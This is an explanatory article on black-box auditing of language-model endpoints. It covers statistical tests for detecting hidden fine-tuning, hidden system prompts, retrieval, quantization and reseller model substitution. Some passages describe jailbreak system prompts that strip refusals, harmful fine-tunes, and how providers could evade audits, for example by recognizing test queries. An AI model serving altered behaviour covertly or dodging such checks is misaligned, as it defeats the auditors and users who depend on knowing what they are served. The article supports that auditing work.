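# Black-box detection of hidden fine-tuning, system prompts and retrieval in deployed language models

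## What can be hidden behind an endpoint, and what an outsider can observe

A company that offers a language model to the public usually runs it on machines the company controls. Customers send text to an endpoint, the address at which the provider answers queries, and receive text back. At any time, the company can train the model further, add instructions to the start of every conversation, or connect the model to a collection of documents, and its customers may never know. In black-box detection, an auditor tries to find such changes using only queries and the model's answers.

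Several groups want audits of this kind. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, name developers, whose software can break when the underlying model changes; researchers, who need to repeat their experiments; and regulators, who may assess a model once and then assume the provider keeps serving the same one. Document owners have a narrower interest; a publisher, for example, may want to know whether someone else's chatbot is searching its archive.

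A detected change is a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove wrongdoing, because many changes are harmless. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) reports that on 25 September 2026 the company fixed a bug in how two of its models encoded images, which improved their answers to image queries. OpenAI also regularly and openly replaces the model behind its chat-latest endpoint. Unannounced changes can be accidents. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded the answers of its Claude models for weeks before anyone noticed, and at the peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026). Other changes can be deliberate. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) points out that providers can save money by quietly serving a quantized model, whose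 weights are rounded to fewer digits, and that a provider could also serve a model with harmful fine-tuning or with instructions that switch off its refusals. Altered instructions reached users of xAI's chatbot Grok three times in 2025.

### One query, from message to answer

Suppose a bank runs a chatbot on its website, and a customer asks it which savings account to open.

The bank's software places a system prompt in front of the question before sending both to the model. The deployer writes these instructions, and the user usually never sees them. Here they might tell the model to recommend the bank's own products. In Anthropic's programming interface, they go in a separate top-level field of each request, according to the company's *Migration guide*. A developer who calls the model directly fills in that field, but a visitor to the bank's website has no control over it.

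The software may also use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which it searches a document store for passages relevant to the question and gives them to the model with the question. OpenAI's documentation lists the usual ways to search: by keyword, by a structured query to a database, or by meaning, over chunks of text in a vector database. A vector database stores each chunk's embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. The bank's store might hold brochures and price lists. In November 2026, OpenAI launched an openly disclosed version of this arrangement, a set of healthcare configurations in which the model's web search runs over a dedicated index of medical sources.

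The model then receives the instructions, passages and question together and uses its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, to produce an answer. Fine-tuning changes these weights by training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. If the bank had fine-tuned its model on a few thousand conversations in which an adviser praises the bank's own account, the model might well recommend that account even with an empty system prompt and no documents.

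In symbols, the system draws its answer y from a probability distribution

P_W(y | s, d(x), x)

where x is the user's question, s the system prompt, d(x) the passages that the search found for that question, and W the weights. The auditor chooses x and sees y. A recommendation for the bank's account could come from s, from d(x) or from W, and a single answer will rarely settle which.

The three still leave different traces. The system prompt is the same for every question, while the retrieved passages vary with the question, so adding a document to the store may not affect queries on other subjects. Both are text in the model's input, so the model can in principle repeat them. Fine-tuning examples are not in the input and persist only through their effect on the weights, so the model can recite one only if it memorized it during training.

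Providers can also change the precision of the weights, the software and chips that run them, and the routing of requests between servers. These changes matter to an auditor mainly because they also shift the answers, and so can be mistaken for fine-tuning, a system prompt or retrieval.

### Fine-tuning with a small adapter

*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which takes less compute than retraining every weight of a large model. Many of the experiments on hidden fine-tuning use this method.

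A layer of the model multiplies its input, a vector x, by a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns. LoRA leaves W fixed and trains two smaller matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, where the rank r is much smaller than d or k. Their product BA has the same shape as W, and the layer now computes Wx + BAx, which is equivalent to replacing W with W + BA. B starts as all zeros, so BA is also zero and the model behaves exactly as it did before until fine-tuning changes BA.

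Hu and colleagues tested the method on GPT-3, a 2020 model. For one square matrix in that model, d and k are both 12,288, so the full matrix has 12,288 × 12,288 = 150,994,944 weights. A rank-4 adapter has 2 × 12,288 × 4 = 98,304 weights, one for every 1,536 in the full matrix. With adapters on only two kinds of matrix in each layer, the file a customer must save for a fine-tuned GPT-3 shrinks from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

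The provider can add BA to W once and store the sum. The model then runs exactly as fast as before, so response times don't reveal the fine-tuning. Alternatively, the provider can keep the adapters separate and swap them over one shared copy of the model. Two customers of the same endpoint could then receive answers from different fine-tunes, and an auditor's account might never receive answers from the one the auditor needs to test.

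### What comes back, and how much of it

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The software then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, which depend on the temperature, T. If only two tokens were possible, with scores 2 and 1, the first would have a probability of 73% at T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5 and 62% at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 100%, unless two are tied. A token's log-probability is the logarithm of its probability at T = 1, here ln 0.73, or about −0.31.

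How much an outsider can observe depends on the level of access. With black-box access, the auditor gets only the text. Grey-box access adds the log-probabilities of some tokens. White-box access provides the weights, from which the auditor can compute the score of every possible token. If a token has a 73% probability, an auditor with only the text has to estimate that figure by asking the same question repeatedly and counting the answers. After 100 answers, the standard error is still about 4 percentage points. With grey-box access, the token's log-probability gives the figure in one query.

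The log-probabilities an endpoint returns are noisy. When Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks, the log-probabilities kept fluctuating around their averages. Servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch slightly affect the arithmetic. Successive requests may also run on different chips. An auditor who checked only whether two sets of log-probabilities were identical would therefore almost always find a difference, even if the model had not changed.

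Commercial endpoints differ widely in what they return. Chauvin and colleagues queried all 813 endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers. Of the 710 that answered properly, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities on request, but only for the most likely tokens: 5 from Fireworks AI and Azure, 8 from xAI, and 20 from the others. The 164 included endpoints for many open-weight models, all the xAI models on offer, and several OpenAI models.

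Large companies have narrowed access to their newest models. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, OpenAI customers posted an error message stating that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models", although one customer still obtained some from GPT-5.1. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, returns no log-probabilities and accepts no custom temperature. Claude Opus 5, like Claude Opus 4.7, returns an error for any non-default value of temperature, top_p or top_k, the last two of which limit sampling to the likelier tokens. An auditor of these models therefore cannot turn down the randomness of the answers and has to average it out over more queries.

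Reasoning models are also harder to audit because they write out intermediate steps before the answer, and Anthropic omits the text of those steps from its responses by default. The first word an auditor sees may therefore come after hundreds of hidden tokens. Chauvin and colleagues had to drop two endpoints from their 2026 study for this reason, as their method depends on the first token.

### Four questions and what each needs

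"Has this system been altered?" runs together several questions that call for different evidence.

The simplest question is whether anything has changed at all, which an auditor can answer only by comparing the endpoint's answers with a reference. For an open-weight model, the auditor can run the published weights as a trusted reference model and test whether the provider serves what it claims to serve. For a closed model, no such copy exists outside the company, so the auditor has to record a baseline of the endpoint's own answers and compare later ones with it. This comparison cannot reveal changes the company made before the baseline was recorded, because the baseline already includes them.

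Identifying the kind of change is harder than detecting that one occurred. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that log-probability tracking cannot distinguish a model update from a change in the servers. To distinguish kinds of change, the auditor needs examples of each, obtained either by applying every candidate change to a trusted copy of the model or by collecting systems in which the change is already known.

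If each system in such a collection is labelled, an auditor can also use it to find out what the fine-tuning data were about or what the system prompt tells the model to do. *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization* (Helm, Ohata and Priebe, 2026) assumes that the auditor has a labelled collection and can relate a new system's answers to those of the systems in it. The paper applies the idea to all three kinds of change, with tasks on sensitive fine-tuning data, system prompts that covertly persuade, and RAG systems with access to restricted documents. The labels limit what the auditor can learn, so a collection labelled by whether the training data included politics doesn't help an auditor who suspects medical records. An auditor without a collection can sometimes still learn what a system prompt says by getting the model to repeat its instructions.

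The last question is whether a particular document is in the training data or the document store, a problem called membership inference. The auditor needs the document and preferably some similar ones that are certainly absent, because a model may answer correctly about a text it has never had access to if the same facts are common knowledge.

### Tests, false alarms and missed changes

Because answers vary by chance, every comparison needs a two-sample test, a procedure that decides whether two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain. Zhu and colleagues state the two hypotheses for an endpoint and a reference model. The null hypothesis is that both give the same distribution of answers to every possible prompt, and the alternative is that the distributions differ for at least one prompt. An auditor can try only a limited number of prompts, so a test can show that two systems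 differ but not that they are the same. For example, a fine-tune that acts only on one rare phrase will pass any test whose prompts leave the phrase out.

Suppose an auditor asks the bank's chatbot the savings question 100 times in March and 100 times in April, and it ranks the bank's own account first 50 times in March and 62 times in April. The auditor can use a permutation test to check whether luck could explain the gap of 12. She mixes the 200 answers, deals them at random into two piles of 100, records the gap between the piles, and repeats this thousands of times. The gap will be 12 or more in roughly 12% of the deals. This share is the p-value, and it is too large to rule out luck. With 400 answers in each month and the same proportions, fewer than one deal in a thousand would produce a gap as large as the observed one.

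The auditor decides in advance how small the p-value must be for the test to count as positive. This threshold sets the false-positive rate, which is how often the test reports a change when there is none. Power is how often it reports a change when there is one. Suppose the true rate of recommendations has moved from 50% to 62%. With 100 answers a month and a threshold of 5%, the test detects the shift a little more than a third of the time. With 400 answers a month, it detects the shift about 92% of the time, but tightening the threshold to 1% lowers power to about 77%. Reducing false alarms therefore means either missing more changes or sending more queries. Because this tradeoff differs at each threshold, researchers often compare detectors by ROC AUC, a single score that covers all thresholds, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

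A false-positive rate of 1% is strict for a single audit but far too loose for continuous monitoring. A test that runs every hour runs 8,760 times a year, so at 1% it raises about 88 false alarms a year on an unchanged endpoint. The chance of at least one on any given day is about 21%. Real changes are much rarer. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints and found fewer than one suspected change per endpoint per year. At those rates, roughly one alarm in a hundred would reflect a real change.

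The auditor could tighten the threshold to about 0.01%, which cuts false alarms to around one a year but also reduces the test's power. It is often better to act only on two alarms in a row, because most real changes last. A new fine-tune will still be there an hour later, and a test against a fixed baseline should detect it again, whereas a chance result usually goes away. If the errors in successive hours are independent, this rule lowers the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.01%. Independence is a strong assumption, however, because all the hourly tests share one baseline, and an unlucky baseline biases them all in the same direction. Heavy load on the provider's servers can also shift the answers for several hours without any change to the model, the prompt or the documents.

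## Comparing a commercial endpoint with the published weights

For an open-weight model, the auditor's reference is her own copy of the published weights. She has to compare distributions of answers, because looking for identical answers doesn't work even with the randomness turned off. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 queries to commercial endpoints for two open-weight models and to local copies, with every system set to choose its most likely next token. The endpoints' outputs never exactly matched those of the local copies, probably because chips and serving software differ in their arithmetic.

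### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this comparison into a formal two-sample test. The auditor picks a set of prompts and sends each one several times to both the endpoint and her reference model, with the same temperature and length limit. The null hypothesis is that both systems give the same distribution of completions for these prompts.

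The test needs a measure of similarity between two completions, which statisticians call a kernel. Gao and colleagues count the positions at which both completions have the same token:

k(y, y′) = Σ_i 1{y_i = y′_i}

They call this the Hamming kernel, after the Hamming distance, which counts the positions at which two strings differ. From it the auditor computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between reference and endpoint:

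MMD = (average k between two reference completions) + (average k between two endpoint completions) − 2 × (average k between a reference and an endpoint completion)

If both systems have the same distribution, a completion resembles those from the other system as much as those from its own, and the MMD is zero on average.

Suppose the prompt is "Behind the house stood" and each system completes it three times. The reference model writes "the old barn", "the old shed" and "the red barn". The endpoint writes "an old barn", "an empty shed" and "an empty barn". Each word counts as one token. The three pairs of reference completions have the same word in 2, 2 and 1 positions, an average of 5/3, and the endpoint's three pairs also average 5/3. The nine mixed pairs have 7 matches in total, an average of 7/9. The MMD is 5/3 + 5/3 − 2 × 7/9, or about 1.78.

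A permutation test then shows whether chance could explain that value. The six completions can be split into two groups of three in ten ways. The actual split gives the largest MMD, and the next largest is 0.67, so the p-value is 1 in 10. This is the lowest p-value possible with three completions per side, which is why a real audit needs more prompts and more samples. In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues instead calculated the p-value by drawing both samples from the reference model 1,000 times and counting how often the MMD reached the observed value.

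The MMD built on the Hamming kernel depends only on how often each token appears at each position, so it can miss differences in how tokens are combined. For example, if one model writes "red barn" half the time and "old shed" the other half, while another splits evenly between "red shed" and "old barn", the MMD between them is zero. A kernel that counts only exact matches between whole completions can detect such differences in theory, but long completions almost never repeat, so a small sample contains almost no matches. On multilingual Wikipedia prompts, the exact-match version detected 4-bit quantization about 5% of the time, compared with 93% for the Hamming version.

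For the main simulation, Gao and colleagues made four altered versions of each of five open-weight models from the Llama and Mistral families. Three had weights rounded to 16, 8 or 4 bits. The fourth carried a watermark, a slight bias in word choice that lets a provider recognize its own text. Each model continued 25 prompts, which were snippets of Wikipedia in five languages, for up to 50 tokens. With an average of 10 completions per prompt and a false-positive rate of 5%, the test's median power to detect the alterations was 77.4%.

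The test's power varied widely around that median. It always caught the 8-bit version of Llama-3 70B but caught the 8-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B only 8% of the time, barely above its false-alarm rate. Power also drops when the auditor compares characters instead of tokens, which is often necessary because many commercial endpoints return only finished text. For the 8-bit version of Llama-3 8B, power fell from 79% to 30%, then rose to 96% with 50 completions per prompt.

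In a separate experiment, Llama-3 8B was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of either Wikipedia text or computer code. After one epoch (a single pass through the examples, here 42 updates to the weights), the test detected each fine-tune more than half the time. The prompts were Wikipedia snippets in both cases, so training on code had changed how the model continued encyclopedia articles. This suggests that an auditor may be able to detect a hidden fine-tune without knowing its subject. But the experiment used full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, and a small adapter might change responses to unrelated prompts less.

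### The Llama endpoints of summer 2024

In July and August 2024, Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints, run by nine providers, that served four Llama models. Providers commonly serve models at 16 bits, so the researchers flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit weights. They used 25 Wikipedia prompts for all the models and added 20 coding problems and 20 chat instructions for the two smaller ones. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

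The eleven endpoints that failed were all four from Amazon Bedrock, all four from Perplexity, two from Groq and one from Fireworks AI. Every endpoint from Azure, Together AI, Deepinfra, Replicate and Anyscale passed. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI and states that the company did not see the results before publication.

On the Wikipedia prompts, the outputs of Perplexity's Llama-3 8B were about as far from those of Meta's published weights as the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo were. Perplexity's version also solved none of the coding problems, while the published weights solved 17%. Amazon's version of the same model failed the audit too but solved 19%, so an endpoint can fail the test without giving worse answers.

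The 20 passes are weaker evidence than the 11 failures. When the researchers ran the same procedure on their own 8-bit copies of the two smaller models, it flagged one 12% of the time and never flagged the other. A provider serving either model at 8 bits would therefore probably have passed. The results also apply only to that summer. Anyscale withdrew its endpoints during the study, and by October Together AI had changed the template it wrapped around prompts for Llama-3.1.

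### Ranking one answer among a hundred

Model Equality Testing sends the same prompt to the endpoint many times, which customers rarely do. The Rank-based Uniformity Test of Zhu and colleagues sends each prompt to the endpoint once and repeats it only on the auditor's own machine. In their experiments, an audit used 100 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations and, for each one, collected one answer from the endpoint and 100 from the reference model.

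The auditor reduces every answer to a score. At each step, the reference model ranks its vocabulary from the most to the least likely next token, so every token in an answer has a rank. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks. An answer whose tokens rank 1st, 1st and 4th scores (0 + 0 + 1.39)/3, or 0.46, while one with only top-ranked tokens scores 0. The auditor computes all the probabilities with its own copy of the reference model, so the endpoint needs to return only text.

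She then finds where the endpoint's answer falls among the m reference answers to the same prompt:

r = (number of reference answers with a lower score + U × number with an equal score) / m

U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the endpoint serves the same model, its answer is one more draw from the same distribution and is equally likely to take any place in the order. Over many prompts, the values of r should spread evenly between 0 and 1.

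The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far they depart from an even spread. After sorting the n values from smallest to largest, the auditor computes

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ_i ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r_(i))²

With four prompts, evenly spread values would be near 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Observed values of 0.10, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.90 give an ω² of 0.02, which is no cause for suspicion. Values of 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 give 0.61, above the 5% threshold of a little over 0.4. In the second case, the endpoint repeatedly produces words that are unlikely under the reference model.

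Zhu and colleagues tested the method against a provider that sends only a fraction of queries to an altered model. They measured the test's power at every fraction from 0 to 1 and reported the area under that curve. This area is different from both ROC AUC and the power against a provider that always serves the altered model. An area of 0.89 could mean, for example, that the test never detects the altered model when it receives less than 11% of queries and always does when it receives more. A test that cannot detect the altered model scores about 0.05, its false-positive rate.

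The harmful fine-tuning experiment used LoRA adapters for Llama-3.2 3B and Mistral 7B, trained on 500 examples from a dataset of harmful questions and answers. The rank test detected the change within the first epoch, or about 16 updates, and its power increased as training continued. It had a larger area under the curve than Model Equality Testing throughout. It also detected adapters trained on 500 ordinary instructions, so a detection did not indicate whether the fine-tune was dangerous.

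Each hidden system prompt was one of three jailbreak prompts, which push a model to drop its refusals, added to Mistral 7B or Gemma-2 9B. The table gives the areas for these prompts and for quantization, with both tests limited to 100 queries to the endpoint.

| Hidden change | Rank-based Uniformity Test | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak system prompt | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.82 |
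| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 0.39 to 0.64 | 0.21 to 0.63 |
| Weights rounded to 8 bits | 0.05 to 0.13 | 0.04 to 0.16 |

Both tests caught the jailbreak prompts easily but mostly missed 8-bit rounding. The jailbreak prompts give the model a new persona that affects nearly every answer, whereas an instruction to recommend one bank's savings account would leave most ordinary conversations unchanged. The high figures in the first row probably don't apply to such an instruction unless the auditor happens to ask about savings.

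The researchers also tried four commercial endpoints. Two endpoints for Llama-3.2 3B, at Nebius and Novita, differed clearly from the published weights by both methods. On Hugging Face's endpoint for Mistral 7B, Model Equality Testing rejected every time, while the rank test rejected 19% of the time. The endpoint was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position and made the position-by-position comparison unreliable. After the researchers restored the space, Model Equality Testing rejected 21% of the time.

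### What text alone misses, and the case for hardware

Cai and colleagues tried to defeat several text-based methods, mostly by quantizing the model. One method trains a classifier to recognize a model by its style. In earlier work, such classifiers had told different models apart about 98% of the time. But when trained on 10,000 samples from each version, they distinguished 8-bit models from the originals with roughly 50% accuracy, no better than chance.

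Asking a model to identify itself was no more useful. Models named their family and developer but answered questions about details such as size and precision correctly less than 5% of the time. A system prompt telling Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models that they were Meta's LLaMA made their answers unreliable. Benchmark scores didn't help much either, because they barely changed. Rounding Llama-3 70B's weights to 8 bits, for example, lowered its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, from 78.2% to 77.8%.

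In Cai and colleagues' tests, Model Equality Testing had less than 20% power to detect quantized versions of three small models. Gao and colleagues had reported 79% for one of the three, Llama-3 8B, so power seems to depend heavily on details of the set-up. The method did better on two 70-billion-parameter models, but its power fell to about 5%, the same as its false-positive rate, when only a fifth of the sampled answers came from the 8-bit versions. A dishonest provider may also recognize test queries and treat them differently from ordinary ones.

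Log-probabilities gave a stronger signal, but they too are noisy, and not every provider returns them. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method available to users was reliable against a determined provider, and considered hardware-based methods instead.

Their proposal relies on a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a processor that the machine's operator cannot tamper with. Recent NVIDIA chips have one. The hardware can attest to the software and weights it has loaded, and a customer can check that attestation against known values. To measure the slowdown, the researchers ran Llama-3 8B on a single NVIDIA H100 with and without the protection. With 64 simultaneous requests, throughput fell by about 3%, from 971 to 943 tokens per second. With one request at a time, it fell by about 15%.

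Attestation moves the customer's trust from the provider to the chip's manufacturer. It also requires the provider to cooperate by running software that outsiders can inspect and giving customers a way to verify the weights. To cover hidden system prompts, the attested software would also have to include whatever assembles the model's input, because a prompt doesn't change the weights.

### Auditing resellers of closed models

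For closed models, an auditor can still check whether a reseller delivers what the developer sells. Resellers, or relays, offer many companies' models through one account and claim to pass each request on to the developer. Two audits from 2026 use the developer's official endpoint as the reference, so they cannot detect changes the developer has made.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares factual answers at the edge of a model's knowledge. Most models agree on common facts, and a model's answers about very obscure ones vary from one query to the next. The method uses questions between these extremes, to which a model repeatedly gives the same answer, right or wrong, and other models give different ones. For example, a model might always give the length of a minor river as 212 kilometres when it is actually 187. A repeated error is as useful to the auditor as a correct answer,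 because she checks only whether the answers match the reference model's.

She has the official endpoint generate hundreds of such facts, all with numerical answers, and asks about each again with different prompts and settings. She keeps the questions whose answers stay the same, then asks the full list once more to measure how often the official endpoint's answers change. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, they changed on 3 of 224 questions (1.3%). Because such a small count could be affected by chance, she uses the 99% upper confidence bound on the error rate, about 4.4%.

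Finally, she puts the same questions to the reseller and asks how likely its number of mismatches, k, would be at that error rate:

p = Pr(X ≥ k), where X ~ Binomial(n, p₀)

With n = 224 and p₀ = 4.4%, the p-value falls below 5% at 16 or more mismatches. One reseller passed with 12 mismatches, and two others failed with 30 and 98.

In controlled trials on 16 commercial endpoints, the method detected all 155 substitutions of a model in the same price class or a cheaper one, with no false alarms in 16 tests of unchanged endpoints. Fang and colleagues then audited six anonymized reseller platforms and found that 7 of 28 combinations of platform and model were inconsistent with the official endpoint. At a 5% false-positive rate, chance alone would produce one or two inconsistencies. Six of the seven involved Claude models, and two of those six were close to the threshold.

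Lower-priced versions seem to fail more often. On seven platforms that sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price, the cheaper version failed on five and the more expensive one failed on one. That pattern would fit resellers secretly substituting cheaper models, but Fang and colleagues say that independent evidence is needed to establish the cause.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a cheaper test. It uses five prompts that ask a model to choose from a short list of options, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models have stable biases when asked to pick at random, and these biases differ between models. The auditor collects 1,000 answers to each prompt from the official endpoint, stores the counts, and later compares them with 50 answers to each prompt from the reseller.

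Suppose one prompt asks for a colour. The official endpoint returns blue 700 times, red 200 times and green 100 times, and the reseller returns them 25, 15 and 10 times. If both endpoints gave each colour at the same rate, the reseller's expected counts, based on the pooled data, would be about 34.5, 10.2 and 5.2. Pearson's chi-squared statistic takes the squared difference between each observed and expected count, divides it by the expected count, and adds up the results for both endpoints. The total is 9.6, with a p-value of about 0.008.

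The Cauchy combination test merges the p-values from the J prompts:

T = (1/J) Σ_j tan(π(1/2 − p_j)), combined p-value = 1/2 − arctan(T)/π

A very small p-value contributes a very large number, so one revealing prompt can outweigh several uninformative ones. If the other four prompts each had a p-value of 0.5, they would contribute zero, and the combined p-value would be about 0.04, still below 5%. The plain average of the five p-values would be 0.40.

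Miao and colleagues tested all 240 ordered pairs of 16 models, claiming one model while serving the other, and ran 1,000 audits per pair. Evidence of a difference was strong for nearly all pairs, including those from the same family. For the four claimed models they examined more closely, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time. An audit of 250 queries cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents. The researchers knew what each endpoint served, so these controlled experiments measure the test's accuracy but do not measure how often resellers cheat.

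### What a rejection leaves open

A rejection shows that the endpoint's answers differ from the reference's on the auditor's prompts, but it reveals little about the cause. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the test reacted to 4-bit rounding, a harmless fine-tune, a harmful fine-tune and a jailbreak prompt, and it summarized each as a single p-value. An auditor who saw only that number could not tell whether the provider had used 4-bit rounding to save money or had removed the model's safety training.

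A difference in sampling settings can also lead to a rejection. When Gao and colleagues compared a model at temperature 1 with the same model at 0.5 or 1.5, their test rejected at least 97% of the time. In their audit, Perplexity's completions of one Wikipedia snippet were more alike than the reference model's, and all three gave the same publisher and year for a book. A temperature lower than the one requested would have that effect, but so could fine-tuning or an added instruction.

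The auditor can also cause a difference by using a different prompt template from the provider. The standard template for Llama-3.1 inserts the current date before the user's message. Gao and colleagues noticed that the providers reported fewer input tokens than this template would produce, and switched to the older Llama-3 template, which has no date. With the default template, their reference model would have received extra text that the endpoints did not, in effect a small system prompt.

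Whether a test should be sensitive to the system prompt depends on what the auditor wants to know. Fang and colleagues wanted to detect swapped models without accusing resellers who merely add instructions or retrieved passages. They selected questions whose answers such additions don't change, then tested five unchanged models under six combinations of role prompts, temperatures and retrieval. Their method raised no false alarms in 30 trials, while in their runs Model Equality Testing rejected the unchanged models 29 times. An auditor looking for hidden instructions or a hidden document store would want many of those 29 rejections, and Fang and colleagues' method would have missed them.

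Miao and colleagues' test is more sensitive to such additions. Even minor configuration changes caused some models to fail it, and they state that the test alone cannot distinguish a substituted model from retrieval, tools or other changes in how the provider serves the model. A reseller that fails their test but passes Fang and colleagues' factual questions is perhaps more likely to have changed the prompt than the model. This is only weak evidence, because a light fine-tune could also change which colour a model names as its favourite without affecting its recall of facts about rivers.

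## Monitoring one endpoint for small fine-tunes

An auditor of a closed model usually has no trusted copy of it, so she compares the endpoint with its own earlier answers. She has to repeat the comparison often to notice a fine-tune soon after the company deploys it, so the cost adds up. A single audit by Model Equality Testing costs less than a dollar, but Chauvin and colleagues estimate that sampling one GPT-4.1 endpoint this way every hour would cost $146 a year. They developed two much cheaper methods that send a very short prompt and read only the first token of the answer, one using log-probabilities and the other using only text.

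### Averaging the log-probabilities of one token

In log-probability tracking, the auditor sends the letter "x" several times, each time asking for one token of output and the log-probabilities of the likeliest candidates. Later she does the same again. Log-probabilities fluctuate even on an unchanged endpoint, so she averages each token's values within each set of responses and measures how far the averages have moved:

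S = (1/n) Σ_i |a_i − b_i|

Here a_i is the average log-probability of token i in the first set, b_i is its average in the second, and n is the number of different tokens that appear in either. The endpoint returns only the top few tokens, so a token may appear in one response and not in the next. When a token is missing from a response, the auditor assigns it the lowest log-probability in that response, because its actual value cannot be higher.

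For example, three tokens might average −0.40, −1.50 and −2.60 in the baseline and −0.46, −1.41 and −2.63 a week later. The shifts are 0.06, 0.09 and 0.03, so S is 0.06. If each log-probability varies between requests with a standard deviation of 0.02, two sets of ten responses from an unchanged endpoint would typically give an S of about 0.007, so 0.06 is strong evidence of a change. With a standard deviation of 0.2, they would typically give about 0.07, so 0.06 is not evidence of a change. The auditor doesn't need to know the noise level, because a permutation test on the pooled responses accounts for it.

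The method works even though the letter "x" is unrelated to whatever the company may have changed, because fine-tuning usually alters weights throughout the model, and the model uses those weights for every prompt. Training on medical records can therefore shift the probabilities of the tokens that might follow "x", even if by far too little to notice in the text. Longer prompts barely help; of the 16 that Chauvin and colleagues tried, the longest, at about 33 tokens, had a ROC AUC only about one percentage point higher than the shortest.

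### The TinyChange benchmark

Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to find the smallest change that each method can detect. It turns one open-weight model into 58 altered versions, ranging from barely changed to badly damaged. Some versions are fine-tuned, either fully or with LoRA, on 1 to 512 examples, with one update per example. Others have some or all of their weights removed, starting from about a thousandth, or have random noise added to every weight. The researchers applied TinyChange to five models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, which gave 290 altered versions.

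They deliberately made the fine-tunes hard to detect. The training examples were real conversations with GPT-4, which resemble what such models already write, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was only one millionth. They also mixed the test prompts with random user prompts to make the log-probabilities as noisy as on a busy server. They ran 1,000 tests comparing each altered version with the original and, as a baseline, 1,000 comparing the original with itself. Each test used ten answers per prompt from each side of the comparison.

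They compared log-probability tracking with Model Equality Testing and a simple benchmark test, which checks whether a model's accuracy on 100 algebra questions from MMLU has changed. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals, and the costs are for GPT-4.1.

| Method | ROC AUC | Hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | $332 |
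| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | $146 |

The first two intervals overlap, so the advantage in accuracy over the algebra questions is uncertain, although the difference in cost is not. But 14 cents buys only one request an hour, so an auditor on that budget needs ten hours to collect the ten new responses for a test.

Log-probability tracking was clearly better at detecting the smallest changes. It kept an AUC of at least 0.9 with as few as about one weight in a thousand removed, compared with one in 16 for the algebra questions and half for Model Equality Testing. It could also detect full fine-tuning after a single update, but all three methods performed poorly on LoRA fine-tuning.

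### Why LoRA is harder to detect

Chauvin and colleagues measured how far each kind of fine-tuning moved the weights of the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They used the L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

| Updates | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning ÷ LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | about 3,000 |
| 16 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | about 1,400 |
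| 256 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻³ | 250 |

After 256 updates, the LoRA model had moved about as far as the fully fine-tuned model had after one.

The researchers' explanation is geometric. Let D be the change that full fine-tuning makes to one weight matrix. Any matrix can be broken down into independent directions, each with a strength called a singular value, σ. The size of D depends on all of them:

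‖D‖ = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ_n²)

An adapter of rank r can change the matrix in only r directions. If it reproduces the r strongest directions of D and nothing else, its size is

‖D_r‖ = √(σ₁² + … + σ_r²)

which cannot exceed ‖D‖. With singular values of 4, 2, 2 and 1, for instance, the full change has size 5, the best rank-1 approximation has size 4, and the best rank-2 approximation has size 4.5.

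This argument explains the direction of the difference but not a factor of 3,000. In an n × n matrix, the r strongest directions hold at least r/n of the sum of squares, so the full change can be at most √(n/r) times as large as its best rank-r approximation. That is a factor of about 11 for a matrix with 1,000 rows and columns and the rank of 8 used in TinyChange. The adapters also covered only the model's attention layers, which adds to the gap, but probably not enough to explain the rest.

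Much of the rest probably comes from how LoRA starts. B is all zeros at first, so changing A has no effect on the output, and the first update moves only B, by a tiny amount. The change to the weights is smaller still, because that amount is multiplied by the small numbers in A. As B grows, later updates have more effect, which fits the fall in the ratio from 3,000 to 250. Rounding may matter too, because the researchers stored the weights at 16-bit precision, where a very small change to a much larger number is rounded away.

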